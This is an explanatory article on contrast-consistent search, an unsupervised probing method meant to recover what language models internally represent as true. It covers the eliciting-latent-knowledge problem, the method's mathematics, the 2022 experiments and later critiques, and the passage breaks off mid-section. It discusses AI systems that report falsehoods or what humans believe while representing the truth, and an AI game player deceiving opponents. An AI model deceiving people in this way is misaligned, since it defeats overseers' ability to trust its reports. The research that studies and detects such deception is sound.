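# Contrast-Consistent Search: The Rapid Rise and Fall of a Method for Finding What Language Models Know

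## What the method was meant to do and how it works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a technique for getting answers to yes-or-no questions from a language model, a neural network whose basic training is to predict text. It uses the numbers the model computes internally rather than the answer the model writes, and it learns without being given any correct answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) presented the technique in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a preprint of 7 December 2022. The first published reservations appeared the same month in the blog post *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*. On 15 December 2023, Google DeepMind published a critique, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, in which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that CCS and similar methods pick up whatever feature of the data stands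 out most, which may or may not be the truth.

Most of the interest came from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Alignment researchers had been discussing the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for about a year. The problem is how to get a model to report information it holds internally, even when no person can check the report. CCS seemed to offer an approach to this problem that ran on existing models and could be described in a few lines of mathematics.

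### Activations, probes and principal components

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using the vectors around them. The vectors that come out of a layer are its activations, also called hidden states. Here $\phi(x)$ denotes the activation vector that a chosen layer produces at a chosen token of the text $x$. By default, Burns and colleagues used the last token in the last layer. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can draw on the entire text.

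The individual numbers in such a vector have no assigned meaning. To test whether the vector nonetheless carries some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. The usual form is

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each entry of $\phi(x)$ by the corresponding weight in the vector $\theta$, then adds up the results and a constant $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps this sum to a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. Geometrically, $\theta$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text's activations lie. A "truth direction" is a $\theta$ for which true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other.

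Supervised training uses labeled examples, such as a thousand statements each marked true or false. Logistic regression, the standard method for a probe of this form, adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Burns and colleagues trained a probe this way on the correct answers and treated its accuracy as a ceiling for CCS. Unsupervised training uses only the activations, so it has to rely on some pattern in them.

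The simplest unsupervised tool in this story is principal component analysis (PCA). Picture the activation vectors as a cloud of points $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and shift the cloud so that its mean lies at zero. The first principal component is the direction $u$, of length one, along which the points spread out most, that is, the one with the largest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u^\top z_i)^2.$$

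The second component is the direction of greatest spread among those at right angles to the first, and so on. If the cloud consists of two clumps, the first component often runs from one clump to the other, and splitting the points at zero along it then gives two groups. These groups are unlabeled. They may correspond to true and false statements, or equally well to long and short texts or texts about sport and about finance, depending on which difference accounts for most of the spread.

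### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating many locks, sensors and other devices. At its core is a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and computes what the camera will show next. A search procedure then selects actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many candidate sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a fake picture of it, and the predicted footage would look perfect.

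But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, and this representation is the latent knowledge. Using the word "know" here requires few philosophical assumptions. For Christiano and colleagues, the clearest case is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but answers "no" when asked directly whether the event happened.

An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People cannot label the hard cases, so they label easy ones, where the footage leaves no room for doubt, and hope that the reporter will also answer the hard ones correctly. But at least two quite different reporters fit the easy labels. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal variables into the terms of the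 question. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, for example, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and answers according to where it is. The "human simulator" computes what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the sequence of actions, and outputs that conclusion.

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on the easy cases, so they have the same training loss (a measure of how badly the outputs fit the labels, which training tries to reduce). The labels therefore don't favour the direct translator, which is the honest one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference between them with two imagined worlds. In the first, the diamond is safe. In the second, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the footage is identical. When asked whether the diamond is still on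 the pedestal, the human simulator outputs "Yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator outputs "Yes" in the first and "No" in the second.

The problem gets worse if the people who write the labels make mistakes. The human simulator then fits the labels better than the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces those mistakes, and training would therefore select the wrong reporter.

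More careful labelling does not obviously help. Christiano and colleagues consider having someone who secretly tampered with the camera write the labels, since that person knows what happened. A reporter that imitates a naive onlooker would fail on those examples. But one that imitates an ideally thorough human, who checks for every trick a person could have thought of, would pass them all and still go wrong when the vault's AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants would extend human understanding to more such facts, but Christiano and colleagues still see a gap between what people could understand and what the vault's AI might know, because ordinary training may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process whose findings must be explained to people.

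The Alignment Research Center then invited the public to try, received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers change when the world changes but the footage stays the same. The Center replied with a counterexample, a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story compatible with the footage. Its answers vary as the proposals require, but they don't reflect what actually happened.

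Chatbots have the same problem. If people reward a language model for answers they believe, the model may learn to output the truth, or it may learn to output whatever its questioner believes. Both behaviors can fit the training data. In a comic example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a user asks such a model for an important superintelligent insight, and it answers that all problems are the fault of the user's outgroup. Burns and colleagues were concerned with more ordinary cases. Training on human text can teach a model to repeat common misconceptions, training for engagement can teach it to produce compelling falsehoods, and training for the approval of human raters does not correct errors that the raters cannot detect. They attributed the problem to the training objective rather than the model's abilities, so they did not expect larger models to fix it.

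A method without labels is appealing because it keeps out human labeling mistakes, and so removes the advantage that faulty labels would give the human simulator. The talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, by a co-author of the DeepMind critique, argues more generally that as systems get stronger, people find it easier to measure how well a system performs than to learn its reasons, and that where labels for those reasons are missing, both the methods for extracting knowledge and the checks on those methods have to work without them.

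Removing the labels only removes a bias, so something else has to single out the direct translator. Burns and colleagues also changed the standard of success. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training strategy for which nobody could construct even a hypothetical failure, while Burns and colleagues treated the problem as empirical and thought researchers could make progress on it with existing models.

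### From a question to a normalised pair

CCS was supposed to use logic to single out truth from the other features in a language model. Exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few other features are likely to behave like this, a claim that later critics disputed. CCS therefore looks for a direction in activation space along which statements and their negations come out as opposites. Training changes only the probe and leaves the language model fixed. If the activation vector has $d$ entries, the probe has just $d+1$ adjustable numbers, the weights in $\theta$ and the constant $b$.

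The method works only if such a direction exists. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the model must be able to evaluate whether a text is true, and must actually do so while processing it. They do not claim to know when these two conditions hold.

The procedure starts with contrast pairs, which are made by answering a question both ways. For example, the question "Are cats mammals?" gives the texts "Are cats mammals? Yes", written $x^+$, and "Are cats mammals? No", written $x^-$. Exactly one is right, and whoever builds the pair does not need to know which. Any two mutually exclusive answers will do, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Open-ended questions fit less well because they have no ready-made second answer that must be false if the first is true.

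Next, the language model processes both texts, and the experimenter records the activations $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the input text and the decoder produces the output. When Burns and colleagues used activations from the encoder, they fed it the proposed answer together with the question, because otherwise it would have received the same input twice.

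The two vectors now differ in two respects that matter. One comes from a text that ends in "Yes" and the other from a text that ends in "No"; and one comes from a true text and the other from a false one. Only the second difference is of interest, but the first is likely to be large. Normalisation is meant to remove it. The experimenter computes the mean $\mu^+$ of all the "Yes" activations and the mean $\mu^-$ of all the "No" activations, and subtracts each from its own group:

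$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-.$$

A toy case with a single number per text shows the effect. Suppose the final word contributes +10 for "Yes" and −10 for "No", and truth contributes +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. With two questions, one whose correct answer is "Yes" and one whose correct answer is "No", the mean is +10 for the "Yes" texts and −10 for the "No" texts, and the numbers are as follows.

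| Question | Right answer | "Yes" text, raw | "No" text, raw | "Yes" text, normalised | "No" text, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 11 | −11 | 1 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 9 | −9 | −1 | 1 |

In the raw numbers the sign gives away the final word. After normalisation it gives away the truth.

This works because the right answer is "Yes" for one question and "No" for the other. If it were "Yes" for both, both "Yes" texts would have the raw value 11, the mean would also be 11, and subtracting it would remove the information about truth along with the information about the word. Smaller imbalances do less harm. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the right answers in each dataset, which requires knowing the answers. They also rescaled the vectors by their average length, but found this less essential than subtracting the means. Farquhar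 and colleagues divided by the standard deviation instead.

According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), normalisation removes the most salient feature of the differences between paired texts, so that the hoped-for knowledge can stand out. But it may not remove that feature completely. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* gives the example of a number in the activations that is +1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", but has the wrong sign some of the time, say in one text out of ten. The mean over the "Yes" texts is then 0.8. Subtracting it turns +1 into 0.2 and −1 into −1.8, so the signs don't change. The same happens in reverse for the "No" texts. The sign therefore still reveals the final word nine times out of ten, and a probe could use it. Burns replied by email that in practice the method seemed to work and did not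 seem to find odd features of this sort. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* accepts this answer, at a time when there was little other evidence.

### The loss, with numbers

The probe now turns each normalised vector into a number between 0 and 1, which should represent the probability that the text is true. Training needs a target for these numbers, and without labels the target has to come from the pair itself. The first part of it is the consistency loss:

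$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\right]^2.$$

It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one and grows as they depart from that. On its own it is useless, since a probe can satisfy it by giving 0.5 to every text: set all the weights and the constant to zero and the job is done. The second part, the confidence loss, penalises this kind of fence-sitting:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left\{\,p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\,\right\}^2.$$

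The confidence term is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Burns and colleagues interpret it as a second logical requirement, the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. On its own, this term also has a trivial solution, because a probe that gives 0 to every text brings it to zero. A probe can get arbitrarily close to this solution with a large enough negative $b$. The full CCS loss adds the two terms, so that each rules out the other's trivial solution, and averages the sum over all contrast pairs.

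Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for the "Yes" text of a question and 0.2 for the "No" text. Consistent outputs would sum to 1, so a "No" output of 0.2 would require a "Yes" output of 0.8. The consistency loss is therefore $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. The smaller of the two outputs is 0.2, so the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The total loss is 0.05. The table shows the losses for this pair and some others.

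| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column holds the prediction. Both $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ ought to be the probability that the answer is "Yes". The loss only nudges them towards agreement, so in practice they differ a little, and CCS takes their average:

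$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\,\right].$$

For the outputs 0.9 and 0.2 this is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$. Anything above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

The outputs in the third row, 0.4 and 0.4, violate consistency and are no more informative than 0.5 and 0.5, yet their loss is lower. This is because the confidence loss rewards a low value for the smaller output but not a high value for the larger one, which pulls the probabilities down. Farquhar and colleagues noticed this bias, saw no justification for it, and used a symmetrical version of the loss instead.

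The toy numbers from the previous table show why the loss needs normalisation. On the raw values, the simplest possible probe, $\sigma(z)$, gives the "Yes" texts, at 11 and 9, probabilities very close to 1, and the "No" texts, at −11 and −9, probabilities very close to 0. The loss is practically zero, but the probe has only learned to recognise the last word, so it answers "Yes" to every question. On the normalised values, with a weight of 5, the outputs are about 0.993 and 0.007 for the cats and the other way round for the sum. The loss is again practically zero, but this time the answers are right. The two outcomes are hard to tell apart from the loss alone, because it is low for any direction that puts the two texts of each pair far enough on opposite sides of the threshold. Which directions are available depends on how the data is prepared.

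Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, finds the probe's direction by starting from random values of $\theta$ and $b$ and adjusting them step by step to lower the loss. Because the result can depend on the starting point, Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which again requires no labels.

Contrast pairs can also be used without the CCS loss. The two texts of a pair differ only in their final word and in whether they are true, so once normalisation has removed the effect of the final word, the difference $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ should mostly reflect truth. Burns and colleagues collected these differences for all questions, found their first principal component with PCA, and answered "Yes" or "No" according to the sign of each difference along that component. In the toy case the differences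 are 2 for the cats and −2 for the sum, so splitting at zero separates them correctly. This variant, one form of what they call contrastive representation clustering, has no consistency or confidence term. It did almost as well as CCS in the original experiments, which later gave critics a reason to ask how much the logical part of the method contributed.

### Two groups without names

The last two rows of the loss table point to a gap in the method. Outputs of 1 and 0, which mean "Yes", have zero loss, and so do outputs of 0 and 1, which mean "No". This is correct for a single question, since the answer has to come from the activations. But the same symmetry holds for the entire dataset. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant turns each probability $p$ into $1 - p$. A perfectly consistent and confident probe remains so after this change, even if it goes from getting every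 question right to getting every question wrong.

When the two probabilities don't sum to 1, the loss differs between a probe and its reverse. Reversing the probe in the worked example changes 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so the total drops from 0.05 to 0.02. The averaged probability of "Yes" falls from 0.85 to 0.15. If "Yes" was the right answer, the reversed probe is wrong but has the lower loss. This is the same downward bias that the symmetrical loss of Farquhar and colleagues corrects. Even the corrected loss does not show which of the two groups contains the true statements. PCA has the same limitation, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

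Burns and colleagues sketched a way to tell which group is the true one in an appendix. Suppose the probe places two statements in different groups, say "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237", so one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, whichever of the two is true, and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The false group is therefore the one where the probe puts the "and" statement. This needs no labels, but it does require that the model can handle compound statements and that the probe sorts them by the same feature as the simple ones.

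Instead of using this procedure in their experiments, they compared the predictions with the correct answers to the test questions in both orientations and reported the higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues call this step truth-disambiguation. Under this rule, no probe can score below 50 per cent, and one that gets four out of five questions wrong counts as 80 per cent accurate.

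## The original experiments of December 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models using ten existing datasets of questions with known answers. They mainly compared it with simply asking the model each question and taking its answer.

### Models, questions and baselines

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoder-only models trained to guess hidden words in a text. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, is autoregressive, meaning that it processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next, as the models behind chatbots do. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have both an encoder and a decoder. UnifiedQA and T0 are versions of T5 trained further on question answering and other tasks.

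In most of the datasets, a "true" text is one whose final label fits the passage before it, so few of the questions resemble "Are cats mammals?". IMDB and Amazon contain reviews to classify as positive or negative. The task in AG News and DBpedia-14 is to identify the topic of a text. In RTE it is to decide whether one passage implies another, and in QNLI whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question. COPA and Story-Cloze involve choosing the more plausible of two causes, effects or endings. BoolQ consists of yes-no questions, and PIQA tests common sense about physical tasks.

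Burns and colleagues turned such material into contrast pairs. For a news item, they drew a wrong topic at random, listed the right and wrong topics in random order as choice 1 and choice 2, and ended one text of the pair with "choice 1" and the other with "choice 2". They drew 1,000 questions from each dataset except COPA, which has only 500, and divided the right answers evenly between the two labels. They trained on 60 per cent of the questions and tested on the rest. Language models can react strongly to small changes in wording, so the researchers wrote or borrowed about nine prompts per dataset and averaged the results over them. They normally trained CCS on all the prompts for a dataset together, normalising each prompt separately. Of ten training runs, they kept the one with the lowest loss.

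The zero-shot baseline picks whichever of the two labels the model assigns the higher probability. Models often favor one label regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues also tested a calibrated version, which shifts the threshold between the labels until each is picked half the time. This raised accuracy by between four and five points on average. Calibration helps here because the correct answers are also split evenly between the two labels.

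Because RoBERTa and DeBERTa do not generate answers in the ordinary way, the experimenters first trained them on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one implies or contradicts the other. They then took the difference between the "implies" and "contradicts" probabilities as the model's answer. To keep the comparison fair, they ran CCS on the same modified models.

### The main result

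| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Supervised ceiling | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over datasets and prompts. The means exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions, so its zero-shot score partly measures memorization.

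On average, CCS beat the calibrated zero-shot baseline by 4.0 points and the uncalibrated one by 8.4. The supervised ceiling of 83.7 was 16.5 points above the calibrated baseline's 67.2 and 20.9 points above the uncalibrated baseline, so CCS closed about 24 per cent of the first gap and about 40 per cent of the second. The 24 per cent figure is fairer because CCS, like the calibrated baseline, benefits from the even split of right answers, in its case through normalisation.

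The remaining 12.5 points are harder to interpret, because a probe trained with labels can learn what a dataset's compilers count as a right answer as well as whatever the model represents about truth. Part of the shortfall may therefore have little to do with knowledge.

Burns and colleagues calculated that the standard error of these averages, meaning the typical error from sampling the questions, is at most about 0.8 points. The four-point lead is much larger. But the calculation doesn't account for the choice of models, and the lead varies widely between them. It is 12.7 points for T5, 5.7 for GPT-J, 2.2 for DeBERTa and 1.7 for UnifiedQA, while CCS did 2.2 points worse than the baseline on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average lead would be less than two points.

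GPT-J is the only autoregressive model of the six. CCS scored 61.7 per cent on it, under a scoring rule that prevents any result below 50. A supervised probe on the same activations reached 78.1 per cent, so CCS missed most of the information that a linear probe could have used. In 2023, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang investigated the causes of this weakness in autoregressive models in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. They also used compound statements to make CCS fully unsupervised, which Burns and colleagues had only proposed.

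A supervised probe on T0's activations reached 90.5 per cent accuracy, so the activations clearly contain the answers, whatever the source of T0's knowledge. CCS reached 77.6 per cent when trained on one dataset at a time. Training a single CCS probe on all ten datasets raised this to 84.8 per cent, but the same change improved results for the other five models by only 0.3 points on average, a gain that Burns and colleagues call insignificant.

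CCS had a clearer advantage in stability than in accuracy. Its accuracy varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot and 6.9 for uncalibrated zero-shot.

### Separating the probe from the model's answers

CCS was a few points more accurate than the model's own answers, but that does not show that it draws on anything different from them. The method was meant to work when the output is false, so Burns and colleagues tried to make the output false by putting a prefix of absurdly answered questions before each prompt. In the prefix, Abraham Lincoln is president of the United States in 1955, telescopes work by eye beams, and the 1992 Olympics take place on the moon. A model trained to continue text in the style of what came before should then tend to give more wrong answers, even if it represents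 the right ones internally.

The UnifiedQA results seemed to match what the researchers had hoped for. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The results across the full set of models were less striking.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot, no prefix | Calibrated zero-shot, with prefix | CCS, no prefix | CCS, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
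| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

The prefix lowered zero-shot accuracy by more than three points only for UnifiedQA, and accuracy improved for RoBERTa and GPT-J. For models whose answers did not get worse, the experiment cannot test whether CCS stays accurate when they do. With DeBERTa, the prefix reduced the accuracy of CCS more than that of the model's own answers.

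A more serious difficulty is that the models behaved in much the same way when Burns and colleagues replaced the absurd answers in the prefix with correct ones. They report this in a footnote and concede that the prefix may lower accuracy simply because it is unlike the text the models usually receive. If so, the odd input confused UnifiedQA, which is different from the model giving false answers while representing the true ones.

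They offer one observation in favor of the original interpretation. On IMDB reviews without the prefix, the words UnifiedQA considered most probable were "positive" and "negative". With the prefix, many of the most probable words were numbers, like several of the absurd answers in the prefix. This suggests that the model was imitating the prefix in some way, but answering questions about film reviews with numbers again fits confusion about the task as well as it fits imitation of falsehood. The abstract of the paper that Burns and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023 states, without any of these qualifications, that CCS keeps its accuracy when prompts lead models to generate incorrect answers.

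The UnifiedQA result also depended on which part of the network was probed. The figures above come from the encoder. On activations from the decoder, which produces the output, the prefix reduced the accuracy of CCS from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, almost as much as it reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that layers further from the output are less closely related to what the model will answer. CCS also worked better on middle layers than on the last ones in both T5 and UnifiedQA, which is consistent with this interpretation.

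A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that CCS does more than copy the output. It used a version of DeBERTa with only its original training in guessing hidden words, and a prompt that states the sentiment first and quotes the review afterwards:

> The following movie review expresses a [label] sentiment: [text]

The probe still used the activations at the last token, which now belongs to the review. There is no obvious reason for the model's output at that position to indicate the label. To extract an answer from it anyway, Burns and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the word "positive" to "negative" at the last token of each text, then compared the two texts in each pair. After calibration, this method got 71.6 per cent right. CCS got 93.7 per cent, close to the roughly 94 per cent it had reached on this dataset with the MNLI-trained DeBERTa and the ordinary prompts.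 The experiment covers only one model, one prompt and one dataset, Amazon reviews, which is among the easiest in the collection.

### Transfer, small samples and clustering

A probe with high accuracy on one dataset might have learned something peculiar to it, such as which of the two labels is more often correct. To check this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other one, including datasets with different labels, such as "Yes" and "No" instead of "Positive" and "Negative". On most datasets, the transferred probes did about as well as those trained on the dataset itself. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the datasets, 0.6 points more than CCS without transfer. Burns and colleagues speculated that on easy tasks, right and wrong answers differ more sharply in the activations, which would make the direction easier to find.

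"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" concluded that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task, and that CCS may approximately find it. The accuracies overstate the support for this conclusion, for two reasons. First, the experiments normalised the activations separately for each dataset, which helped the probe adapt to new material. Second, the scoring rule chose whichever orientation of the probe gave the higher accuracy on each test set. A direction with true statements at one end for film reviews and at the opposite end for news topics would therefore score well on both, although nobody could use it to tell true from false on a third dataset.

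CCS also needed little data. One experiment trained the probe on only $k$ contrast pairs, for $k = 1, 2, 4$ and so on, with 32 random draws for each value. More pairs helped, but a handful often did well and sometimes one was enough, though results differed widely between datasets. The experiment did use labels indirectly, because the experimenters trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and finding that prompt requires the right answers. The means used for normalisation must also have come from a larger set of texts, because the mean of a single vector is the vector itself, and subtracting it leaves zero.

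If the direction is this easy to find, a method that doesn't use logical consistency might find it too. Burns and colleagues tried two forms of one such method, contrastive representation clustering. The PCA version, described above, has the drawback that spread depends on scale. A network could stretch one direction tenfold in one layer and shrink it again in the next without changing its behavior, but PCA would then favor that direction.

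The second version, bimodal salience search, avoids this by looking for a direction along which the differences $c_i$ between paired activations form two tight groups on either side of zero. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i < 0\} + \operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i \ge 0\}}{\operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i\}}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the variances within the two groups, and the denominator is the variance of all the points together. Suppose four differences have the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 along some direction. The negative pair and the positive pair each have variance 1, and the whole set has variance 5, so the loss is 2/5 = 0.4. For the values −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1, the loss is only about 0.005. Multiplying all the values by ten doesn't change either loss.

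The PCA version averaged 70.1 per cent and bimodal salience search 70.2, compared with 71.2 for CCS. CCS was ahead on DeBERTa, T5 and UnifiedQA. On RoBERTa both clustering versions beat it, and on GPT-J bimodal salience search was 0.2 points better. Burns and colleagues reasoned that if such simple methods can find a direction that tracks the right answers, truth must be a salient feature of the activations, which would explain how CCS can work without labels. Scott Emmons later read the same scores as a sign that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency loss.

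### What the authors claimed, and what the datasets could show

Burns and colleagues described their results as an initial step towards discovering what language models know, as distinct from what they say, and as a proof of concept that this may not require an external source of correct answers. They acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable test. As an example of where this might matter, they gave the board game Diplomacy, in which an AI player has reasons to deceive its opponents but might still represent internally that it is lying. They thought CCS might need changes to work there, for instance to ensure it recovers whether a text is true rather than what the model says about it. They also left open-ended questions, questions without clear-cut answers and better-calibrated probabilities for future work.

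Burns described further limitations that month in a companion post for alignment researchers, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*. He wrote that the paper does not show that existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense, or that CCS can separate what a model believes from what a human would say. He added that it also does not show that the method can recover knowledge no human has, or detect deliberate deception. He called CCS a prototype that still sometimes performed at chance level and seemed less consistent on autoregressive models for reasons he did not understand well.

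He claimed that a method without labels could classify texts as true or false with surprisingly high accuracy. Before the experiments, he had not been sure that it could do better than chance. He loosely compared the result to "unsupervised mind reading". He guessed, however, that the truth-like features of the models of the time might correspond only to roughly what a human would say is true. He expected more capable models to represent their own view as well, and hoped that further constraints could then identify that view.

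His guess points to a limit that higher accuracy could not remove. Suppose a model has one feature that tracks whether an answer is true and another that tracks whether people would call it true. On film reviews, news topics and story endings, the two agree almost everywhere, because people supplied the answers that count as correct. A probe that follows either feature would get nearly the same score, and one could not tell from even a perfect score which feature it followed. The direct translator and the human simulator are similarly hard to distinguish on the easy cases of the diamond vault, except that here the answers are used to evaluate the probe, not to train it.

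With datasets of this kind, researchers can show that the activations contain information about the right answers, and that an unsupervised method recovers some of it, though perhaps less than a supervised probe does. They can also find failures, as with GPT-J. Identifying which feature a successful probe tracks requires questions where the candidate features disagree but the truth is known, such as questions about common misconceptions or texts with a deliberately added distractor.

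## Re-examinations of the results: baselines, random probes and other models

In the original experiments, CCS was a few points more accurate than the models' own answers. Over the following year, other researchers tried to explain this gain, mostly by adding baselines or running the method on other models.

The first objections, in December 2022, concerned the comparisons. CCS's accuracy was still only 71 per cent. The zero-shot baseline used ordinary prompts, although models often do better when asked to think step by step or to act as an AI that answers factual questions correctly, so better prompts might have narrowed CCS's four-point lead. The misleading prefix was a serious test of CCS for only one of the six models. The experiments also scored CCS against the right answers, although its aim is to recover what a model represents as true, so a probe that perfectly recovered a model's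 beliefs would lose points wherever those beliefs were mistaken.

### A floor above 50 per cent

Burns and colleagues scored each CCS probe in whichever of its two orientations was more accurate on the test set. Under this rule, random guessing would average above 50 per cent, even on a balanced set of yes-no questions. A probe that got 40 per cent right would have its answers flipped and score 60, while a zero-shot baseline with the same accuracy would score 40 because its answers were not flipped.

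This rule of keeping the better orientation adds little to the accuracy of random guessing. Most of the test sets contain 400 questions, on which random guesses typically score about 2.5 points above or below 50 per cent, so the better orientation averages about 52 per cent. The rule matters much more if an arbitrary direction in the activations is already related to the right answers, because then only its sign is missing, and the test labels supply it.

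In March 2023, a researcher using a modified version of the original code scored untrained CCS probes, which still had their random starting weights. The test covered GPT-J and the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, the untrained probes averaged about 75 per cent. Trained CCS probes and supervised probes did clearly better.

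A co-author of the original paper accepted that future work should use this baseline, but thought the remaining margin was large. Raising accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent, for example, removes four-fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, since truth may be unusually prominent in a question-answering model like UnifiedQA.

The high scores of random probes suggest that the right answers account for a good part of the variation between the two texts of a pair. A random direction picks up a little of everything in the activations and responds most to whatever varies most, so it could not track the answers well otherwise. The success of PCA on the same differences supports this conclusion.

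The scoring rule is easy to fix in principle. Compound statements can determine the orientation without labels, as Burns and colleagues had proposed and Bashkansky and colleagues tried. A simpler alternative is to choose the orientation using labels for the training questions and keep it for the test, which requires no test labels. Lawrence Chan, who reviewed the follow-up work about a year after the paper appeared, judged that a fairer baseline lowers the headline numbers significantly but that the results broadly hold up. He had not run the experiments, and relied on the random-probe scores and what collaborators had told him.

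The original experiments also depended on labels to balance the training data, which is impossible when the questions are unlabeled. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail without this balance, and the earlier toy example of normalisation suggests why. In that example, truth contributes +1 to a true text and −1 to a false one, so if "Yes" is right for a share $q$ of the questions, the variance due to truth among the "Yes" texts is $4q(1-q)$. This is 1 for a balanced dataset but only 0.36 when "Yes" is right for nine questions in ten, which makes truth harder to distinguish from other sources of variation.

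### Many directions with nearly the same accuracy

The March 2023 re-analysis also found evidence in favor of CCS. A single probe trained on all the selected datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, so the method was not just finding a different quirk in every dataset.

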